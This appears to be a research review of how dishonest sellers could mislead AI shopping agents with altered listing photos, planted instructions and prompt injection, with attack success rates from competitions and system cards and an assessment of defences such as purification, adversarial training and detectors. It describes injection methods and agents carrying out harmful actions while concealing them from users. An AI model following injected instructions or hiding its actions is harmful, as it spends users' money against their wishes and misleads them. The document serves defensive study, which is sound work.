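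Some models resist manipulation better than others. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market where AI agents bought from businesses run by other agents. They tested invented awards, made-up popularity, scare stories about competitors and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while injected instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. The manipulation was all text, so the results don't show how either model would treat a dishonest photo.

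Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims, but under some conditions it and GPT-4o always accepted the first offer they received. All the models tested chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. This bias rewards the fastest business even if a slower one has a better offer.

### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

If agents respond this strongly to honest listings, a change in what an agent buys doesn't by itself prove manipulation. One possible criterion for manipulation is whether the listing deceives the user. Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness as their criterion, and every sentence in their tests was supposed to be true of the product. This criterion fits the clearest cases of harm, since a buyer who asks for a red bicycle and receives a blue one has been misled whether a person or an agent did the shopping. An honest seller can also follow it without knowing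 which model a customer uses.

Some listing photos that mislead a shopping agent would also fool people. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make photos more appealing while keeping the same product, house, person or hotel recognisable. Better lighting or a more attractive background is ordinary advertising. But the changes that made hotels more popular included more luxurious furniture, which a guest who books the room won't find there.

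This line has a weakness, because some altered photos make no claim. Pixel changes that move a picture towards the general idea of a desirable product don't state a colour, a price or anything else that a buyer could check. The rule could still condemn these photos on the grounds that the seller deceives the user about why the agent recommended the product, but it would then also condemn a truthful description that a seller had reworded to suit the agent, and would lose much of its clarity.

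The line could also be drawn at content that affects the model but not a human viewer. People who do their own shopping can see when a photo is flattering and allow for it, but neither the buyer nor the marketplace's moderators can allow for a change they can't see. This line can be tested, at least in principle, by showing the original and altered versions of a photo to people and to models.

In a test of this kind by Cherep and colleagues, edits to listing photos shifted the choices of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and of 154 people. In paired comparisons, people chose the original photos about 30% of the time and the final versions 62% to 68% of the time. Under this second line, the edits would count as marketing, but an adversarial perturbation that people can't see would not.

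The line is too strict in one respect, because sellers have good reasons to write for machines. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) coined the term "mecha-nudges" for changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They distinguish these from prompt injection because the agent keeps all its options. In more than six million Etsy listings, they found that after ChatGPT's release the text held more information about which products an AI model would select. The increase was over 40% of the maximum possible, while a study with people found little or no change in what they learned from the text.

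That result means a model's decision became easier to predict from the listing. It doesn't mean the sellers were cheating, or that agents chose their products more often. Sellers may have imitated successful listings or added details that a model could use. A rule against everything that affects only models would catch all of these sellers, but it would allow the false bestseller badge because people can read it.

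The second line avoids the first of these problems if it is narrowed to say that a listing is manipulative when it sways the agent through something the buyer couldn't inspect. This allows an extra line of specifications, which the buyer can read and check for accuracy, but rules out a hidden perturbation, even in the photo of a red bicycle that the seller has described honestly. The false badge is still covered only by the rule against deception, so a marketplace would have to enforce both rules.

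## Attacks on commercial agents and evidence from live websites

The commercial agents in use in late 2026 run on newer models than almost all of those tested in experiments so far, and their makers train and guard them against injection. The best test of these protections is an attacker who keeps trying. A public competition with prize money and the laboratories' own tests come close to this, but both mostly measure attacks that use written instructions. Some of the agents read these instructions from a screenshot, much as they would read lettering on a seller's photo, but neither source gives a separate success rate for uploaded images.

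### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it and designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Participants competed for $40,000 and didn't know which model they were attacking.

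Each scenario had a harmless user request, one place where the attacker could write, and one harmful action the attacker wanted. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's software, and in 15 it worked on code. The other eight were computer-use scenarios, in which the agent saw screenshots and operated a mouse and keyboard. The organisers built simple web pages for these eight, for jobs such as taking bookings or moderating content, and the attacker's text appeared in a sidebar, an advertisement or a similar spot.

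The computer-use scenarios are the closest to the bicycle case because the model received the attacker's words as pixels. However, the words appeared in the page's own clear type. The attacker didn't have to fit an instruction onto a small photo or hide it there, and didn't alter pixels to change what the model perceived. The results therefore show how often a model obeys an instruction it can easily read on the screen.

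In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the text before asking for a verdict. Of all 271,588 attempts, including these drafts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%.

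| | All models tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 3.2% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Tools | 4.8% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Computer use | 3.1% | 16.2% | 1.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models and Claude Opus 4.5 the least. Attacks on both succeeded about twice as often when the models worked from screenshots as when they used tools. On average across all models, attacks succeeded less often with screenshots, but the two averages cover different groups of models, because three of the 13 couldn't process images and weren't tested in the computer-use scenarios.

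Participants eventually found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios covered by the results, which exclude four from an opening round, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37. Successes accumulated fairly steadily against every model, so there was no sign that attackers had run out of ideas, even against the most resistant one.

The concealment rule makes the agents look somewhat safer than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the criteria for its final message in about 53% of those cases, and

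0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

which is the 8.5% in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second check in only about 24% of the cases where it had acted, so its 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. An agent that buys the wrong bicycle and openly reports the purchase has still spent the user's money, though the user at least has a chance to cancel.

An attack that has already succeeded once is also far more likely to succeed than an average attempt. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Claude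 Opus 4.5.

An attacker who can defeat the most resistant model therefore has a text that works on most of the others. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. WebMirage's computed images, by contrast, seldom worked outside the family of models that Han and colleagues built them on. A seller who doesn't know which agent a buyer uses would probably do better with written instructions, provided the agent can read them in the photo.

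More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a weak correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar test scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers attribute most of the variation to how each company trains its models.

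The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to trigger, while a seller would have neither advantage. At the organisers' request, companies switched off the filters that normally surround their models. Most of the models also ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many products use. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as real-world attack rates. Participants also spread their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

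### What the laboratories report

Newer figures come from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes two tests on agents that operate a screen or a browser.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Scenarios and attempts | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
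| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

In the computer-use test, Gray Swan's attack software refined its attacks directly against the scenarios, and two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The safeguard in this test was a set of probes that inspect incoming content for anything that looks like a planted instruction. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a second program that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, so the 2.64% figure is for the model alone, not a version that customers can use.

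A result of zero leaves room for a real risk. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 1,100 attempts, the limit is about 0.3%. But the 29 successes against the unguarded model all came from 10 scenarios, so repeated attempts at one scenario were far from independent. Treating the 110 scenarios as the sample gives a more cautious limit of about 2.7% on the share of similar situations in which auto mode might fail.

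Anthropic's browser attacks also weren't tailored to the newest model or to auto mode. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, developed the attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them. In Anthropic's coding tests, when Gray Swan trained its attack software for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate against unguarded Fable 5.1 rose from 9% to 57% on the same 40 scenarios. For Claude Opus 5, it rose from 3% to 91%. A low success rate for one attacker is clearly a poor guide to how the next will do, though the size of the increase may be different for attacks through screens, since these arrived through text and code.

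Opus 5's reported results also changed on a benchmark that Gray Swan compiled from its competitions. In July, the news site The Decoder reported that an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8%, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changing how it ran the test. The Decoder had also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the September card, attacks on the unguarded model succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios, but none succeeded with auto mode on.

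On the same benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding, none with tools and 1.0% overall. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, but the comparison isn't perfectly even, because each company's model had different safeguards and Qwen 3.8 wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios.

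Resistance also varied between tests of the same model. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of Anthropic's models in the browser, where attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time. When it operated a computer, they succeeded 2.25% of the time, about thirty times the rate for Fable 5.1. In computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without it. This suggests that the competition, where most models ran without reasoning, may overstate the risk for products that use reasoning.

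When Anthropic's filters for cyberattacks or biological weapons flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 handled 11% of attempts. Roughly 17% of those succeeded, which made up 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Fable 5.1 handled about 84% of attempts, of which eight succeeded, or just under 1%. The flagged attempts may have contained stronger attacks, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. Still, a buyer's exposure depends partly on when the product switches models.

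None of these figures covers image attacks alone. Anthropic's browser scenarios present attacks "via screenshots or page reads" and produce one combined rate. Academic benchmarks can separate the two routes. WASP (2025) puts its instructions in the text of forum posts, and VPI-Bench (2026) puts them on the screen. A laboratory could also separate them by testing the same instruction first in a listing's description and then on its photo.

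Anthropic's tests have a second gap, which matters more for altered photos. They measure how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction, but a photo that only misleads the agent about a product contains no instruction. A model with a zero attack success rate on all of these tests could still buy the wrong product because of such a photo.

OpenAI and Google have published less detail than Anthropic. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the three companies' safety documents in the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported injection results for tools, coding, computer use and browsers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported one test, which used known attacks on *connectors*, the links between a model and outside services such as email. Google reported no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

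OpenAI has since released figures for its own models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat, and higher ones when they came through tools or outside content. The gap persisted in the next generation. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks is close to the 2.64% for unguarded Fable 5.1 in a browser, but the similarity means very little. The two companies used different attacks, and the percentages don't show how many tries each attacker had or whether any of the attacks came through a screenshot.

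OpenAI says its stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also called injection an open challenge for the agent in its Atlas browser.

Companies replace their models so quickly that even these results describe earlier versions of the products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. It reports that Opus 5.5's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 followed in November.

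### Why a low rate can still matter

The user of a shopping agent cares about the chance that something goes wrong over months of use. If every exposure to an attack succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an attack success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 0.07% rate that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 in computer use, the chance is 7% after 100 exposures and 51% after 1,000.

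An exposure here means that the agent looks at a hostile picture, and most pictures are harmless. Suppose that one listing photo in 10,000 carries an attack, and that an agent looks at 200 photos on each shopping trip. One trip in 50 then includes a hostile photo. If 1% of those attacks succeed, one trip in 5,000 goes wrong. Few people would ever shop often enough to notice, but a million such trips would produce about 200 successful attacks. (The one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody can do this calculation for a real marketplace without knowing the true share.)

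The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in which a single attempt against an agent operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt and 99% by the thirtieth. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the test used 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later computer-use test did, those rates would correspond to successful attacks in 11 and 8 scenarios. That would mean attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts in others.

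The successful attacks against Fable 5.1 in the browser were also clustered. The 29 successes occurred in only 10 of the 110 scenarios, compared with about 26 expected if they had been distributed at random.

An average success rate of 1% could mean that every hostile photo fools an agent once in a hundred views, or that one photo in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. The expected number of successes is the same, but in the second case one seller can mislead nearly every buyer who uses that agent, and the buyers can't protect themselves by trying again. The reuse tests by Wu and colleagues point towards the second case, since most of the altered photos that had worked once on GPT-4o worked again when the user's request changed.

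A seller can also buy access to the same agent, test versions of a photo on their own listing and keep the one that works, although they can't revise it during a stranger's shopping session. Tests that allow many attempts per scenario are therefore a better guide to the risk from such a seller than single-attempt rates. Anthropic's models have improved a great deal by that measure, assuming the two tests below were similarly difficult. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in about 11 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.6 in February and in two of 14 against Fable 5.1 in September.

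### Attacks outside the laboratory

Test results can't show how many people attempt these attacks. In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler described two campaigns on live websites that used instructions hidden in the pages' text. They are evidence that attackers, not just researchers, now write web pages aimed at AI agents. A security firm can search page code for hidden text across many sites at once, but that search would miss an instruction that exists only in an image's pixels, so the campaigns reveal little about attacks that use images.

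Researchers have come close to a real attack through an image but have not carried one out against an actual victim. Brave and Trail of Bits showed, in demonstrations they controlled, that commercial products would act on instructions in images. Han and colleagues used pages from live sites but did not put their altered photos on those sites. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without any user action. The vulnerability shows how serious an injection could be in a widely used office product, but it doesn't establish how often criminals try one.

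The number of detected attacks through photos is a poor estimate of how common they are. A small number could mean that they are rare, which would be unsurprising because dishonest sellers have simpler options. They can lie in the description, buy reviews or paste a false bestseller badge on the picture, and these tricks work on people as well as agents. Building a perturbation takes technical skill, and it may fail on whatever closed model the buyer uses. The profit on a single used bicycle would hardly justify the effort, but it might be worthwhile for a seller with thousands of listings.

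A small number of reported attacks could equally mean that people don't notice them. The buyer sees a completed purchase and a sensible explanation. If the bicycle turns out to be blue, the buyer would probably blame a careless seller or an ordinary mistake by the agent. Current agents make enough mistakes that a few caused deliberately would be hard to spot. The sale and the listing also look normal to the marketplace, whose moderators have the photo but can't see the agent's reasoning. The company that runs the agent has that reasoning, but it may not keep the photo.

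These explanations apply to some kinds of attack more than others. A marketplace that ran text recognition on its uploads would find at least the cruder examples of text planted for an agent to read. A lack of reports would therefore be reasonable evidence that planted instructions are uncommon on sites that look for them. It would be much weaker evidence that perturbations are uncommon, and weaker still for photos that only sway an agent's choice between acceptable products.

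## Processing and checking images before the agent uses them

The marketplace can inspect or change a seller's photo at upload, and the agent's maker can inspect or change the page or screenshot before the agent's model receives it. An adversarial perturbation depends on particular pixel values, so processing that shifts those values may make it ineffective. Text in the photo survives processing better, because a model can usually still read text that a shopper can read.

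| Treatment | What it does | What it could disturb | How it may harm the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Describes each small block of the picture as a mix of patterns and rounds off the finest ones | Perturbations, tiny or faint lettering | Fine detail and small print disappear |
| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Perturbations, tiny lettering | Text and edges soften |
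| Random noise | Moves each pixel value by a random amount | Perturbations | Photos become grainy and harder to recognise |
| Resizing | Replaces several pixels with one | Perturbations, small lettering | Small text disappears, and hidden text may emerge |
| Text recognition | Extracts the words in a picture so that a filter can scan them | Written instructions | Checks take time and may block harmless captions |

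Text recognition is the only treatment here that targets written instructions, and it does nothing against perturbations. It has to run on the image as the model will receive it, since shrinking an image can reveal hidden text. The extracted text should go only to the filter, not to the agent's language model, which is where VisionTasker sent it.

### Compression, blur and noise

Han and colleagues tested image treatments against WebMirage, their attack that makes an agent click the listing an attacker has chosen. They treated every product photo on the page because a defender wouldn't know which one the attacker had altered.

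| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Noise of up to 8 steps | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Noise of up to 16 steps | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Clean accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that the agents completed without an attack. Blur did not lower clean accuracy, but it stopped few attacks. The strong noise halved the attack's success rate but made the agents fail four in ten ordinary tasks.

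A defence that lowers clean accuracy does so on every shopping trip, while attacks may be rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 trips include a photo made with WebMirage. JPEG compression would then prevent about three wrong clicks and cause about 105 ordinary tasks to fail. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong click did more than about thirty times as much harm as a failed task. (The 20 trips are invented, and a newer model might cope better with compressed photos.)

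Noise worked far better against Chameleon, the attack that makes an agent open a chosen web address, than against WebMirage. Zhang and colleagues simulated a social media site, RedNote, that adds noise of up to 8 steps to each upload. Chameleon's success rate fell from 60.8% to 11.8% on LLaVA and from 26.4% to 1.1% on OS-Atlas. The same amount of noise left WebMirage at 81.4%, even though its perturbation budget was half of Chameleon's. One possible reason is that Chameleon has to make the agent produce a whole web address without an error, while WebMirage needs only a short label.

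Zhang and colleagues found that the noise visibly degraded photos, which could put off a site's human users. Their results show the benefit of the defence, but they didn't measure how well the agents did their ordinary tasks with the noisy pictures.

Compression and blur also reduced the success of attacks in *MissClick* (2026), a study of models that convert an instruction into a position on the screen. Attacks that only had to cause a wrong click succeeded 75% of the time on OS-Atlas and 73% on UGround. Either treatment cut those rates to below 21% and 17%, respectively, and cut the success rate of attacks aimed at one particular wrong position to below 5%. Accuracy on unattacked images dropped by up to five percentage points on OS-Atlas and by less than one on UGround.

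In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied why random noise can undo a computed change to a picture. They measured how similar a model's internal representation of an altered picture was to that of the original, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. In a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP image encoder, the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise to the altered picture. Noise moved the representations of unaltered pictures much less. The computed change seems to push a picture into an unstable region of the model's internal space, and noise tends to move it part of the way back.

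### When the attacker expects the processing

The attackers in these tests hadn't prepared their images for compression or blur. An adaptive attacker takes the processing into account when calculating changes to an image and looks for ones that survive it. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that researchers first proposed JPEG compression as a very effective defence for image classifiers, and later work bypassed it entirely. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, compression greatly reduced the success of an attack on shopping agents, but an attacker who allowed for compression recovered much of the loss.

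Ordinary website processing may offer little protection. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, simulated a site that shrinks each photo to half its width and height, compresses it and enlarges it again. They built shop pages with five products and altered the photo of one wrong product, using changes designed to survive this kind of processing. An agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B chose that product on 37 of 60 pages without the processing and on 31 with it.

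Lin and colleagues also tested *diffusion purification*, which rebuilds the picture instead of only disturbing it. The method first adds enough noise to mask much of the perturbation. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from pictures, then reconstructs a clean-looking image. The table compares this method with simpler treatments that reduce accuracy on clean images by a similar amount.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Correct choices, attacker unaware | Correct choices, adaptive attacker |
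|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purification | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purification with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The last row is the most promising result for any image treatment in these studies, but it comes from only 60 pages. Lin and colleagues describe the figures for adaptive attackers as upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. However, the adaptive attacker had an advantage that a seller wouldn't have, because it computed each image for the exact page on which the researchers tested it. Its perturbation budget was also 64 steps, four times that of WebMirage. People could see the changes but still recognise the products.

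Speed is a bigger obstacle. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* rejected diffusion purification as too slow for an agent that has to process a new screenshot at every step. Lin and colleagues adapted a method that originally took 46 seconds to rebuild a shop page once. They cut this to about one second on a high-end graphics processor, with much the same protection. But the agent based its choice on four rebuilt copies, so each page would take about four seconds if the software made them one after another. This would add well over a minute to a shopping trip through 20 pages.

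Purification can also destroy text in an image. Diffusion models often work at a fixed size, and existing purifiers shrink each picture to fit. When Lin and colleagues shrank photos to 256 by 256 pixels, accuracy on questions about the text in them fell by 36 percentage points. When they rebuilt the photos in full-size tiles instead, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but that result required a majority vote over 20 copies.

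In these tests, treating only the product photos lost about as much accuracy as treating the whole page. The agent relied heavily on the photo of the requested product, so a defender has to disturb the same pixels that the agent needs to see. When the researchers blanked out that photo, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about the same as guessing among five products.

Simple noise did better in some of the tests by Malik and colleagues. Adding it restored much of the model's accuracy on captions and questions, even though the attacker expected noise and averaged the calculation over many noisy copies. They caution that the result doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Their perturbation budget was 8 steps, compared with 64 for Lin and colleagues, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

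### Changing the labels instead of the picture

WebMirage makes the model write the label of the attacker's listing, such as "A" or "21". Han and colleagues tried replacing these labels with random six-character codes that changed at every step. The software recorded which code belonged to which element, so it could still carry out the model's command. An altered photo now had to make the model write a code that didn't exist when the attacker prepared the photo.

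On 630 retail tasks, this cut the average attack success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 100% to 15.9%, which makes the agents almost useless. The two rates fell by similar proportions, so much of the apparent protection may come from the models' difficulty in matching a code to a product and writing it correctly. If a model can rarely write the code for the listing it has chosen itself, an attacker can't often make it write the code for a particular listing.

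The results for individual models fit this explanation. MiniCPM-o had the lowest attack success rate (5.5%) and the lowest clean accuracy (5.3%), while Phi-3 Vision had the highest of both (17.7% and 29.4%). Han and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to use random codes, but it is unclear whether the protection would last, because a model that became better at writing the code for the right bicycle might also become easier to steer towards the wrong code.

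### Comparing descriptions of the same photo

A *consistency check* compares two descriptions of an image for conflicts. In Wu and colleagues' version, the agent's main model receives each image on the page separately and writes its own caption. If this caption conflicts with the one from the small open captioning model, the main model's caption replaces it.

The check cut the captioner attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 31% to nearly zero, because the attack works on the small captioner but seldom on the main model. A defence that needed less computation, in which GPT-4o reworded the untrusted text before the agent used it, reduced the rate only to 27.5%, because a false caption is still false after rewording.

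The check needs one extra model call per image, and 70% of the web pages in the tests had more than ten images. A developer who can make this many calls could also drop the small captioner and let the main model describe the images.

An attacker can also target the check, which relies on GPT-4o's own captions. The encoder attack corrupted those captions in 38% of cases, so Wu and colleagues give 38% as an upper bound on the attack's success against an agent with the check. The real rate would probably be lower, because an agent doesn't follow every false caption.

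A consistency check only reduced WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 90.5%, while clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. The check compares an image's caption with the agent's interpretation to find conflicts, but WebMirage can succeed without creating one. Both descriptions can correctly report a blue bicycle while the altered pixels make the model output that bicycle's label. The check would probably also miss a photo that makes a listing more attractive to an agent without changing what the agent thinks the photo shows.

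### Image encoders trained on altered images

Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive to small pixel changes. *Adversarial training* does this by attacking the model during training and teaching it to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training picture, δ for the pixel changes, ε for the perturbation budget and L for the model's error. The inner part searches for the change that causes the largest error. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, averaged over the training pictures.

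Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often retrain only the image encoder and put it back into an existing model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this with the CLIP encoder in a LLaVA model in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). When pictures were altered by up to 2 steps per pixel, the ordinary model answered 2.5% of questions about them correctly and the retrained model answered 30.1%. On unaltered pictures, retraining lowered average accuracy from 55.3% to 47.5%, and accuracy on questions that required reading text in a photo fell from 45.3% to 25.2%. The drop in text reading is a serious loss for an agent that has to read prices and buttons.

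Malik and colleagues argue that this approach limits the protection, because the new encoder has to stay close enough to the old one for the rest of the model to understand it. They instead trained LLaVA around encoders that other researchers had trained on altered images from the start, using very large collections of pictures and captions. The table compares one of these encoders with FARE, a retrained CLIP encoder, on attacked pictures with changes of up to 8 steps.

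| Image encoder | All questions, clean | All questions, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Large-scale adversarial training | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 16.4% |

A larger encoder of the last type almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean text questions. The model answered 42.3% of them correctly, and 17.8% under attack. Better training can therefore reduce the loss of clean accuracy, although an attacker could still make the model answer many questions wrong.

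When the rest of the model was also trained on altered pictures, accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The same training lowered the clean accuracy of a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder from 54.5% to 36.5%, and that model still got every question wrong under attack.

In these tests, the attacker only had to cause a wrong answer, but a dishonest seller usually needs a particular one, such as a caption that describes the blue bicycle as red. When Malik and colleagues tested attacks that aimed for a particular answer, nearly all succeeded against the ordinary encoder. They also largely succeeded against FARE at a budget of 8 steps, but the encoders with large-scale training suppressed them. This suggests that a hardened captioner could make the captioner attack much more difficult, though Malik and colleagues used only 25 pictures and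 allowed changes half as large as Wu and colleagues did.

None of these encoder tests involved an agent, and the models are small by current standards. A developer who builds on a closed commercial model can't replace its encoder and has to rely on the model's maker to harden it. A hardened encoder also offers little protection against written instructions, since hardening is meant to preserve the model's ability to read.

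### What a marketplace can do at upload

A marketplace can process a photo once and protect every agent that later sees it, while an agent's maker has to repeat the work on each visit as the user waits. A four-second check would be slow for an agent but would hardly matter to a seller posting a listing. The marketplace also has the original file, whereas an agent that works from screenshots sees only a resized copy surrounded by other listings.

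Changing photos is harder for a marketplace than checking them, because its human customers see the result. The site could show people the original and give agents a compressed or rebuilt copy, but it would need to know which visitors are agents. An agent using an ordinary browser would normally receive the same picture as a person. An attacker can also prepare for a treatment that the site applies identically to every upload, as in the web processing that Lin and colleagues simulated.

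Scanning avoids this loss of quality but can produce many false alarms. Suppose that one uploaded photo in 10,000 is hostile, and that a scanner catches 90% of hostile photos and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million uploads, it would catch 90 of the 100 hostile photos and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged photo in a hundred would be hostile, so removing every flagged listing would mostly punish honest sellers. (These rates are also invented.)

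The marketplace can also narrow the list by checking whether the same account has posted several flagged photos, whether other accounts have uploaded near-identical files, and whether buyers have complained that items didn't match their pictures. An agent that sees one listing for a few seconds doesn't have this history.

A marketplace that finds a hostile photo can remove it, recheck the seller's other listings and suspend the account. An agent that detects one can skip the listing, but the photo stays online for the next agent. A suspended seller may return under a new name, but would lose the old account's ratings and sales history.

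## Detectors, action checks and warning prompts

Compression and noise alter every image, including harmless ones. Other defences leave images unchanged and try to detect an attack, or at least its effect on the agent. These defences differ mainly in the information they use.

| Defence | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The page, as a screenshot, page code or both, sometimes with the user's request | Raises an alarm before the agent acts |
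| Action guard | The user's request and the agent's proposed action, often with a screenshot | Blocks the action or asks the agent for another |
| Warning prompt | No input of its own | Tells the agent's model to ignore instructions in web content |

A detector can stop the bicycle seller only if it finds something suspicious in the photo itself. An action guard can miss the attack in the photo and still stop it, as long as it detects that the agent's next step doesn't fit the user's request. A warning prompt leaves the decision to the same model that the photo is meant to mislead.

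### Looking for an attack on the page

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on text and images from six published attacks on web agents, including the altered photos of VWA-Adv. One detector asks GPT-4o whether an image contains a malicious instruction. Another combines five image detectors and flags an image if any of them does.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, used the same benchmark to test a faster detector, which they released in April 2026. SnapGuard works only from the screenshot and looks for two signs of an attack. The first is an unusually smooth picture. The software measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, *g*, and calculates how much *g* varies over the whole image:

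φ = E[g²] − (E[g])²

E is the average over all pixels. A normal web page mixes flat areas with sharp edges, which gives a high φ. Du and colleagues expected attacked pages to have a lower φ and set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless images would fall below it.

The second sign is wording. SnapGuard extracts text from the screenshot and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal faint lettering. It then searches the text for requests for passwords, invitations to click and attempts to override the user's instructions. The whole process takes 1.8 seconds, compared with 14.5 for the GPT-4o detector.

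The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged.

| Image | GPT-4o | Any of five detectors | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot with instructions in a forum post | 93% | 100% | 71% |
| Screenshot with a malicious pop-up | 75% | 85% | 70% |
| Altered photo on its own | 3% | 29% | 75% |
| Screenshot that includes an altered photo | 0% | 12% | 13% |
| Harmless photo on its own | 0% | 4% | 4% |
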